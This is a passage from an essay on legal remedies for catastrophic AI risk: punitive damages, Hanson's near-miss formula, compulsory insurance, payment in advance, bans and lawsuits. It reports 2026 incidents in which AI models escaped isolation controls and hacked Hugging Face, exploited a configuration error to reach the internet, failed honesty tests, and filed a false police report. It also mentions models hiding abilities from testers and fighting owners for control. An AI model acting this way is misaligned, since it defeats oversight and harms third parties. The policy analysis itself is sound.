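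The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, shows how hard the jury's task would be. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI's models escaped controls meant to isolate them during a test of their hacking ability and compromised Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to attack the company. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, calls the reported data loss fairly benign because it consisted of answers to a benchmark. An expert for the victim could argue that models which escape their controls and attack strangers might have done almost anything. OpenAI's expert could reply that the company had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, so their behaviour shows little about the versions it sells. Both arguments are reasonable, and they could lead to awards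 that differ a thousandfold.

Existing law would also be an obstacle to Weil's proposal. American courts require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and the Constitution limits the ratio of those damages to the harm. In the illustration the ratio is already 20 to 1. It would be much higher after a near miss that did little damage, where the proposal has the most to add.

### If no warning comes first

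Punitive damages can't deter a catastrophe that isn't preceded by smaller accidents, or warning shots. Weil says that with 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but that 10 would probably be too few. In the interview he put the largest current insurance policies at about $10 billion. At that limit, and counting each death as $10 million, 1,000 warning shots would cover a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, or a million deaths, while 10 would cover only 10,000 deaths. Human extinction, at 8 billion deaths, would need 8 million warning shots, or 80,000 if insurers could cover $1 trillion, the figure in Weil's article.

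Developers might also prevent the warning accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and answers that awards should depend heavily on how closely an accident is related to the catastrophe. His formula also guards against this, because it raises the award as accidents become rarer. If the developer in the illustration cut the chance of a warning accident from 10 percent to 1 percent without changing the chance of catastrophe, the award would rise to $10 billion and the developer would still expect to pay $100 million.

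But this defence fails once the award exceeds what the developer can pay. If a developer with $10 billion cuts the chance of a warning accident to 0.1 percent, the award should be $100 billion. The developer could pay only $10 billion, so its expected payment would fall to $10 million, although the catastrophe would be as likely as before. A system that hides its faults until it is powerful would have the same effect, even if the developer didn't plan it. Weil says that if warning accidents turn out to be unlikely, governments may need to approve AI systems before release, as they do new drugs.

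### A formula for runaway AI

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed punitive damages for near misses, but with less room for judgement. Hanson's *Foom Liability* deals with a scenario known as "foom", in which an AI system improves itself very rapidly, its values change without its owners noticing, and it escapes their control and kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than many people are, but he wanted a policy that would help a great deal if the danger were real and cost little if it were not. Because the scenario is so specific, he thinks there should be many near misses for each complete disaster. He would hold owners strictly liable for them and set damages at

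*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᴺ.

*H* is the harm to the victims. Lawmakers would choose *M*, which is greater than zero, and *F*, which is greater than one. *N* is how many of these eight conditions helped to cause the harm: the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, intentionally deceived people, had negligent monitors, changed greatly in its values, fought its owners for control of itself, and stole other people's property.

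If *M* and *H* are each $10 million and *F* is 3, an accident that meets none of the conditions costs the owner $20 million. One that meets three costs $540 million, and one that meets all eight costs about $131 billion. Because *M* is greater than zero, an accident that does almost no harm can still be very expensive. Hanson later suggested giving some of the money from such awards to a much wider group than the victims.

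Weil understands why Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but he finds the formula arbitrary. It gives every condition the same weight, and many of them are matters of degree. A jury unsure whether a system was "improving itself" could triple the award by deciding that it was. But Hanson's formula avoids one problem with Weil's, since nobody has to estimate the probability of extinction. Lawmakers make the equivalent judgement once, when they choose *M* and *F*.

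### Compulsory insurance

Neither formula restrains a developer that can't pay, so both Hanson and Weil would require insurance. Weil would have a regulator estimate the most harm a system might do and let the developer release it only with enough insurance to cover that harm. The insurer would have its own money at stake and no interest in winning a race to build the system. Insurance would matter most for developers who think the danger is imaginary, since liability alone would hardly affect them. Harvard College's announcement of a talk by Weil (2026) describes cover that would rise with a system's dangerous capabilities. A reply to Hanson, also called *Foom Liability*, suggests that the most ambitious developers should carry cover for roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Its author first saw this as almost a total ban on advanced AI, and only later as a modest improvement on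 one.

Developers would struggle to buy that much insurance. Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that OpenAI and Anthropic can't get enough cover even for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they already face. Some big insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies, while a few specialist insurers and start-ups, such as Armilla AI and Testudo, are competing to cover it. Many insurers may also be covering AI catastrophes they haven't priced, because their policies don't mention such events. Trout compares this with terrorism insurance. After losing $32.5 billion in the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers quickly limited that cover or stopped selling it. Major building projects and commercial flights stopped, and the government had to step in.

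Trout, who works for a start-up that insures AI risks, is optimistic about what insurers could do. In the 1970s, with very little data, nuclear insurers estimated that serious incidents would occur about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. That was roughly right, whereas the latest government report at the time said once in 20,000 years. Trout would like AI developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, which could set standards for all of them. If developers refused, the government could require them to carry insurance and require insurers to supply it through a shared pool.

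Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will set prices that encourage developers to be safer. Trout concedes that an insurer can get a better return from spending on lawyers than on safety. After some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. Strict liability would reduce this problem, because claimants would no longer have to prove negligence.

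Even a well-functioning insurance market can't price the risk of human extinction. An insurer would sell a developer cheap cover against causing it, because the insurer would never have to pay a claim.

### Paying everyone beforehand

The AI researcher Nate Soares concludes that developers must pay before any harm occurs. Under what he calls "apocalypse insurance", a developer that wants to risk killing people would immediately pay each of them for being exposed to that risk. Nozick considered this kind of payment the fairest arrangement but very expensive to run. Soares argues that a developer commits a kind of theft if it keeps the profits of a gamble and leaves other people with losses it could never cover. He thinks even a strict libertarian should object to this, without having to believe in regulation.

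Soares uses these payments to show what developers would owe if everyone took property rights seriously. He does not propose them as a policy, and he says he has not worked out a full scheme and doubts that the world could organise one. He instead advocates an international shutdown of AI development, enforced by governments.

Even if a life is valued at $1 million, a tenth of the figure used so far, a developer that exposes everyone to a 0.1 percent chance of death owes each person $1,000. For 8 billion people, that comes to $8 trillion.

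| Chance that the system kills everyone | Payment to each person | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 | $8 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 | $80 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 | $800 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) | $1,000 | $8 trillion |
| 1 in 100 (1%) | $10,000 | $80 trillion |

A developer that expected to make $100 billion could afford a risk of at most 1 in 80,000. Valuing each life at $10 million instead of $1 million would make the permitted risk ten times smaller, and it would be smaller still if the developer also owed something on behalf of people not yet born. If the danger from a particular system is estimated at 0.1 percent or more, this form of payment is close to a ban, whereas at one in a million it is a tax that a successful company could pay.

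### Disputed odds, refusals and promised gains

The most serious objection is that nobody knows the probability of extinction. There are no past human extinctions to calculate it from, and informed people disagree enormously. If one expert estimates 1 in 10 million and another estimates 1 in 10, the developer owes either $800 million or $800 trillion. Insurers disagree about ordinary risks too, but an insurer that sets its prices too low loses money and learns from it, whereas extinction would leave nobody to learn that an estimate was too low.

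Weil has a partial answer, though he was defending his own scheme. Any policy on AI depends on some view of the danger, and detailed safety rules also require officials to know which precautions would reduce it. Uncertainty doesn't justify a price of zero. A government could start with a low estimate that few experts reject and raise it as evidence came in. Even at one in a million, every developer of such a system would owe $8 billion. But the government's estimate would then determine how much risk is permitted, and people who think the danger is far greater would have little reason to feel compensated.

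Some people would refuse any sum. A person who is already rich may have nothing left to buy that is worth a large chance of death, and others would object on principle. If the scheme really is a trade, one refusal among 8 billion people is enough to stop it, and young children can't agree to a trade at all. Even if everyone could and did agree, bargaining costs of $5,000 a person, as in the earlier model, would come to $40 trillion before anyone was paid for the risk.

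The scheme could therefore operate only as a liability rule. Soares presents it as a trade that leaves everyone better off, but for a person who would have said no, it is compulsory purchase. He compares the risk to that of an aircraft crashing into someone's house, which people tolerate without being asked. The comparison works for a risk of one in a million but is much less persuasive at 1 percent, because most people would think they were entitled to refuse.

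A developer might also offer to pay later, out of the wealth its system creates. Someone who faces a 0.1 percent chance of losing $1 million breaks even if she receives a little over $1,000 in the other 99.9 percent of cases. If advanced AI makes the world vastly richer, a developer could easily afford to pay everyone that much. Soares would allow some payment in this form, but he sees difficulties. The developer does not own the future it would be giving away, and if a more careful competitor would have produced the same benefits a little later, the first developer can claim credit only for producing them sooner.

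A developer can also promise future wealth without paying anything today. If it had intended to keep 10 percent of all future wealth, it could announce that it will keep 9 percent, give everyone else the difference, and carry on as before. But refusing all such offers seems too strict, since it could block a system that was very likely to cure most diseases and carried a small risk, only because the developer had no cash yet. One compromise would be to make developers give people shares at the start that they could sell immediately. A person who sold her shares for $1,000 would have been paid. If nobody wanted to buy them, the promise was probably worthless.

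### The law in December 2026

No law in effect by December 2026 makes an AI developer pay everyone it exposes to a risk of extinction. The largest legal change is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, which concerns harm that has already happened. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage from defects. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

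Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company does not comply. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, though the company can still try to disprove it.

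The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Only natural persons can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it to recover its losses. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A manufacturer also escapes liability if scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. That could be an important defence for developers whose systems behave in ways that researchers can't yet predict. If the company responsible is insolvent, national governments may set up a fund for the victims, but they don't have to.

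Each member state has to write these rules into its own law, and some are behind. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its act on October 27. Ireland had not even published a draft by December 4, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Italy has gone further with a separate decree on AI. Since September 30, people harmed by an AI system there can rely on a presumption of causation and sue the liability insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) reports that Britain's Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on whether to treat software and AI as products.

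The European Commission proposed a second measure, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify regulation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new liability rules. One Green member wanted them to cover the testing and development of AI as well as its sale. That would matter for accidents like the one at Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

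American law is less settled. California now requires large developers to report what safeguards they have, but its governor vetoed an earlier bill that Trout says would have assigned liability for certain catastrophes more clearly. While that bill was under debate, Anthropic told lawmakers it preferred holding companies responsible for "actual catastrophes" to enforcing rules beforehand. Weil points out that holding companies responsible afterward could not work for extinction, a danger Anthropic's chief executive had publicly acknowledged.

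The attacks of summer 2026 have made liability more popular. According to The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*, supporters of liability now include Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Courts have hardly begun to consider the issue. A nonprofit in California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under a state unfair competition law, and Florida has asked a court to restrict the company's development of new models. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

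### The case against more lawsuits

Not all opponents of wider liability think AI is safe. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member of the European Parliament, argues that the EU's AI Act already provides a full set of rules, although parts of it are not yet in force. Objections in the American debate are more practical. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into competing with their own customers. The concern about open source is understandable, since someone who gives a model away earns nothing from it to pay for insurance.

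Weil responds to the general worry about innovation by arguing that liability slows a developer down only when the expected harm approaches the benefits, which is when the developer ought to slow down. This assumes that developers and their customers receive most of the benefits. Suppose a system would be worth $10 billion to society and do $5 billion of expected harm, but its developer could earn only $3 billion because competitors would quickly copy its best ideas. Strict liability would stop the developer from releasing the system, even though its benefits exceed its expected harm. Subsidies could correct this, but the government would then have to estimate the benefits as well as the harms.

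Liability has other limits even if courts do their job perfectly. Weil accepts that nobody could sue over AI-generated misinformation that distorts an election, or over a company's published research that leads a rival to rush out a dangerous product. Developers may move to countries with weaker laws, and governments that build AI have little to fear from private suits. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would therefore use tort law mainly to fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), because he thinks liability deals most directly with the fact that developers impose risks they don't pay for.

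Weil's argument is strong where the developer knows more than officials do and can pay for the harm it might cause. It is weaker for a system that looks safe even to its insurers and then kills everyone, with no earlier accident as a warning. Weil told Filan that no policy short of an outright ban on building such systems would prevent that.

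## Forbidding AI development: who may lift the ban, and on what evidence

A ban can stop a developer that could never pay for the harm it might do, and it doesn't depend on anyone surviving to sue. But somebody has to decide which AI systems it covers and may also have to decide whether to lift it, and a person's protection from risk depends on both decisions.

### Three kinds of ban

Suppose the law forbids a company from training an AI system that might kill everyone. Under a personal ban, the company may train the system only if every person at risk agrees. Under a public ban, a regulator, a legislature or a majority of voters may approve the training, and people who object are still exposed to the risk. Under an absolute ban, the company may not train the system even if everyone agrees.

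In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, a personal ban is a property rule and an absolute ban is an inalienability rule. A public ban is neither, because a person can't sell her protection under it but can lose it if enough other people decide to give it up.

A bill before the US Congress combines a public ban with an absolute one. Its sponsors, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, explain in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that it would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules and begun reviewing models, and would outlaw superintelligence altogether. Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Congress could still repeal the outright ban, so it would be absolute for companies, regulators and individuals but not for Congress.

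### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, launched in October 2025. Under the proposed ban, no one could develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and the result controllable, and the public strongly supported it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

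One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says the proposal is not a ban in the usual sense, because it only requires adequate safety measures. The proposal is a public ban, like the rule that keeps a new drug off the market until a regulator approves it. But a drug company knows which agency will decide and what trials it must run, while the Statement does not name anyone to judge whether scientists agree. If 80 percent of AI researchers thought a system was safe and the other 20 percent thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of killing everyone, people would disagree about whether that was a consensus.

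An earlier and openly speculative proposal, *The right to protection from catastrophic AI risk*, filled part of this gap. Leading safety researchers, working with US regulators, would first agree on how to build a system that shares human values, and outside auditors would then check each system against the agreed model. The paper accepts that researchers may never reach such an agreement, in which case nobody should build these systems and the public ban would become absolute.

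It is also unclear what evidence could produce a consensus. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, doubts that testing a model before release could produce one. No set of tests covers every situation the model will meet, and a sufficiently capable model might hide its abilities from testers. Running the model to test it may also be dangerous. He recalls that physicists on the Manhattan Project checked whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely but wanted more research, and the project tested its bomb anyway.

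Public support is easier to measure. In a poll that the institute released with the Statement, 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported the current, unregulated approach. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, overstated this result when he concluded that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, since someone can want the race regulated without wanting it stopped. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* reports a March 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters in which 69 percent wanted a prohibition for now.

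### Can a majority consent for everyone?

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a drawbridge that has started to open. The jump would save five minutes but would have a 1 percent chance of killing the passenger and the two family members with him. The passenger would refuse. Häggström remarks that the driver at least asked, whereas the head of OpenAI has asked almost none of the people his products might endanger.

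Suppose instead that two of the three passengers say yes. The third could reasonably demand to get out first. If the driver refused to stop, few people would say that the others had consented on her behalf. Like the chemical plant's neighbours, each passenger can release the driver only from the duty he owes that passenger. Nobody can get out of the way of an AI system that might kill everyone, so everyone who objects is in the position of the third passenger when the driver refuses to stop.

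Häggström nevertheless rejects giving each person a veto. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that anything less than a veto "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" and so should not count as informed consent. But giving everyone a veto would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people, and Häggström thinks this would halt technological progress. He wants collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

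Such an election could give a government the authority to permit a risk without waiving anyone's right. If the state buys a house without the owner's consent, it still owes her the house's value. Similarly, a vote might justify infringing the dissenters' rights against an AI risk, which McCarthy's theory would allow if the benefits were great enough. The dissenters would still have those rights, and could demand strict precautions and payment in advance for the exposure.

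A vote offers some protection because the people who approve the risk also bear it, unlike a chemical company's customers who live far from its plant. But voters may not gain equally. A patient with a fatal disease might accept a 5 percent chance of extinction for a cure, while a healthy 20-year-old has much more to lose. Children and people not yet born can't vote. A national vote also leaves out foreigners, who face the same danger. Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population, so even a unanimous American electorate would speak for only a small part of the people at risk.

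Voters would also have to decide how much total risk to approve across all releases of AI models. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept in return for the benefits of AI. His own is 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure separately to every new model. If each release had an independent 2 percent chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 35th release. Keeping the total risk of 35 releases at 2 percent would require a risk of less than 0.06 percent for each.

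### Using AI products and sharing in their benefits

Using an AI product does not amount to accepting the risks of AI development, though a developer might argue that hundreds of millions of users have done so. Someone who asks a chatbot to check her spelling has agreed to the company's terms for that service, not to its building a much more powerful system that could kill her. Refusing to use the chatbot wouldn't have protected her either. A ferry passenger who reads a warning can stay safe by not boarding, but people who never use AI face the same danger of extinction as those who do.

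Receiving a benefit is even weaker evidence of consent than using a product. Nozick argued that people can't create an obligation by giving someone a benefit she didn't ask for and then demanding payment. If AI produces a cure for someone's illness, it would be odd to say that by taking it she agreed to the risk the developer took years earlier.

Benefits can still matter as compensation. If everyone gained enough from AI, the risk might be fairer, even for people who had refused it. But that depends on who gains. *The perpetual technological cage* gives as a reason for signing the Statement that, without a global consensus, everyone will share the risks of superintelligence but not the rewards.

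### A real and immediate risk to life

People who can't veto a risk may still have a right to have their government control it. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the right to life in international human rights law already requires states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction.

The right to life forbids states to take life arbitrarily, but private companies have no such duty under international law. Druzin and colleagues therefore rely on a state's second duty, to protect people from threats that others create. The difficulty is deciding how much evidence triggers this duty. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), which concerned a killing the police had failed to prevent, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of a particular person.

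A risk of extinction from AI would probably fail this test today. It threatens everyone instead of an identifiable person, and few experts could prove that it is immediate. In 1997 the same court rejected a claim by people living near a Swiss nuclear power station who had challenged the renewal of its licence. They had not shown that the station put them in specific, grave and imminent danger. That case concerned their right to a court hearing, but it suggests that a complaint about an AI system that does not yet exist would be hard to bring.

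Druzin and colleagues prefer a test based on the precautionary principle, under which a state should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious and irreversible harm. They point out that the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, refers to "reasonably foreseeable threats" and says a state can breach its duty even if nobody dies. The committee has also considered a threat from rising seas 10 to 15 years away. The European court has recognised duties over dangerous activities such as running a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes.

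These authorities give more support to a duty to regulate known hazards than to a duty to regulate speculative ones. In the case about rising seas, the committee found no breach of the right to life. The leading waste-site case, *Öneryıldız v Turkey*, reached the European court after an explosion had killed people, and engineers understand explosions at waste sites far better than anyone understands superintelligence.

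Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, the duty would not necessarily require a ban, because states may choose how to protect life and a licensing system might be enough. Some versions of the precautionary principle would make developers prove that their products are safe, but Druzin and colleagues concede that this reading lacks sufficient international support. Enforcement would also be difficult because the largest Western developers are based in the United States, which is outside the European court's jurisdiction and has not agreed to let individuals complain to the UN committee.

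### What AI laws require officials to show

Legislators can set a lower threshold than *Osman*'s. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to assess whether a powerful model could cause "critical harm" and to take reasonable care to prevent it. But the amended bill would have let the attorney general seek the main civil penalties only for a violation that had already caused harm or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. A developer could therefore have breached its duty of care for years before anyone could show that a disaster was imminent.

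The EU's AI Act, by contrast, bans certain practices outright, such as some kinds of social scoring. An official need only show that a system falls within the forbidden category. Druzin and colleagues note that these bans don't directly address human extinction. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models, which include the largest chatbots. It can evaluate a model and require the provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market. An order to withdraw is a public ban on an individual model, and the Commission decides when to impose it.

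Recent laws in Illinois, New York and California rely on audits and disclosure. An official doesn't need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe to show that a developer has failed to publish or report something. But a developer that discloses a frightening risk may have done all that a duty to disclose requires.

The Sanders–Casar bill's pause would cover AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the head of a new department could adjust every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Companies could not train or modify these systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until the department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules. The department could also order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

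| Measure | What officials must show | Who may act |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | For the main penalties, a violation that did harm or posed an imminent risk | California's attorney general |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | That a system falls within a forbidden category | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | For an order to reduce risk, a serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation | The European Commission |
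| Illinois, New York and California laws | That a developer failed in a duty of audit or disclosure | State officials |
| Sanders–Casar pause (proposed) | That training used at least 10²⁵ operations | A new federal department |

None of these measures gives a person at risk a veto. The bill's prospects are uncertain. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders will revive the bill in January. But a Trump administration executive order rules out mandatory licensing of new models, and the president could veto the bill.

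### Suing to stop development

People who don't want to wait for legislators could ask a court to stop AI development under existing law. This would be hard, partly because American law is better at stopping people from repeating dangerous conduct than at preventing a new kind of disaster. A driver who takes an unwilling passenger on a high-speed chase recklessly endangers her even if nobody gets hurt, and a judge would easily see that a chase by boat is similar. Human extinction has no precedent, so plaintiffs would have to persuade the judge that an AI developer is similar enough to a builder who uses poor materials in a bridge, or to the owner of a dangerous animal that keeps escaping.

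Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco on November 12 (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best current model (Athrappully, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, 2026). They argue that the companies' practices create a public nuisance (Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*), and they point to past incidents as well as future danger.

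The complaint begins with the July escape of OpenAI's agents and lists later incidents, including an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police, so it does not rest on speculation alone. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, the plaintiffs also cite a 2025 suggestion by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there was a 25 percent chance of disastrous outcomes, and a filing in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

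But evidence that AI agents hack computers is not evidence that they will kill everyone. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) finds the complaint's claims about evaded safety controls credible but its claims about threats to human existence speculative. A judge who agreed might refuse the freeze and order better containment, which would address the proven danger.

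California's unfair competition law also requires private plaintiffs such as the nonprofits to have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge, and a risk of future extinction doesn't by itself cost anyone money. The judge would also need a way to tell whether a model that is better at biology and worse at programming is "more capable". And a court that weighs hardships would find that a ban would cost the defendants an enormous amount. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI alone is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

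State governments may have an easier time, since they can often sue over unlawful business practices without having lost anything themselves. In September, Florida requested an order that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that the models share human values. That order would put the burden of proof on OpenAI, much as the Statement would put it on the whole industry.

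### Pauses that nobody else could demand

OpenAI imposed some of the clearest limits on AI development in 2026 on itself. Miranda (2026), in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*, reports that the company stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks because of security risks in its forthcoming model, Astra. It paused again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, it also cancelled the model's October release because it had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty.

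These decisions may have made people safer, and OpenAI gave up a product in a fierce commercial race when it cancelled the release. But the decisions gave the people at risk no claim. When Florida asked for its order, OpenAI replied that it had paused training and would resume only with additional safeguards. OpenAI then decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted training on October 1 and disclosed this on October 23. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and said they had not verified the repairs.

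On November 17 OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The company may well have fixed the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. Nobody outside OpenAI could have required it to prove this before the release, just as the neighbours of a chemical plant that closes for a week to check its valves can't object when it reopens.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

People who disagree about bans often disagree about how dangerous AI is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) collects several estimates. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, has put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, and Amodei has said 10 to 25 percent. In a 2023 survey of researchers, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

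These numbers are hard to compare. Amodei's catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" might leave most people alive. Survey respondents estimated what would happen if a certain kind of AI arrived, so someone who doubts that it ever will could give a high answer without being worried. The survey results imply that most respondents thought the chance was below 10 percent. There are no past human extinctions to check the estimates against, so a court or regulator has no obvious way to decide who is right.

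Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, consider even a 10 percent chance plainly unacceptable. They observe that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Few people who accepted the 10 percent estimate would say that companies should be free to proceed. The main disagreement is with people who think the chance is one in a million, or that nobody can sensibly estimate it.

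### The case against banning early

John McGinnis, a legal scholar discussed by Druzin and colleagues, thinks the benefits of AI are certain and substantial, while experts don't agree that it threatens human existence. He would postpone regulation of that threat until officials know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin similarly warn that precautionary rules, driven by exaggerated fears, discourage innovation. An early ban might also target the wrong thing, since legislators would have to define a dangerous system before anyone had built one.

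Delay could cost lives. Suppose advanced AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, and a ban delays it by ten years. The ban costs 10 million lives. With 8 billion people at risk, it saves more lives than it costs only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

10,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 800.

Someone who thinks the total danger is 1 in 100,000 should oppose this ban, since it could save at most 80,000 lives on average, but someone who thinks the danger is 10 percent should support it if it removes even one-eightieth of that danger. The calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for the ban. It also assumes that the ban would block the medical uses of AI, though supporters of the Statement say that narrower tools could deliver many of the benefits without superintelligence.

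The calculation should count only the danger that the ban removes, which may be much less than the whole danger. A ten-year delay achieves little if researchers don't use the time to make AI safer, or if companies elsewhere carry on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They therefore propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would extend to every country. It would monitor AI chips, forbid large training runs and restrict some research. They admit that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, risk leaking sensitive information and create some opportunities for authoritarian governments. They also accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

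McGinnis's advice to wait is sensible if the danger will become clear while there is still time to act. Yuval Shany, lead author of the UN committee's guidance on the right to life, has objected in general terms that a state can't protect life by intervening at the last minute. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who criticizes the precautionary principle, makes an exception for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can determine, though he would choose the cheapest effective response. For AI, the argument for acting early is strongest if a system might hide its faults until it is too powerful to stop.

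### Which remedies need an agreed probability?

A developer that pays people in advance needs to know the probability of harm to calculate the payment, and a regulator who weighs the costs and benefits of a ban needs at least a rough estimate of it. A court asked to stop development must decide whether the danger is likely or serious enough to justify the order. Under all three remedies, disagreement among experts tends to help the developer, because whoever wants payment or a ban must establish the danger.

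Other remedies work without an agreed estimate of the risk. Under a personal ban, each person can refuse for her own reasons and on her own estimate. Officials can enforce an audit duty, a forbidden category or a limit on computing power by checking facts about the company and its system. The Statement's prohibition cannot be lifted while scientists disagree about whether superintelligence would be safe, but keeping it in place doesn't require them to agree on exactly how dangerous superintelligence is now.

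Someone still has to judge the danger when choosing a limit on computing power. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the Sanders–Casar threshold. They chose this limit because nobody knows how much computing power makes a system dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so a company could train a similar model from scratch during the American pause but not under the treaty. An inspector could enforce either rule without judging how likely the model is to kill anyone.
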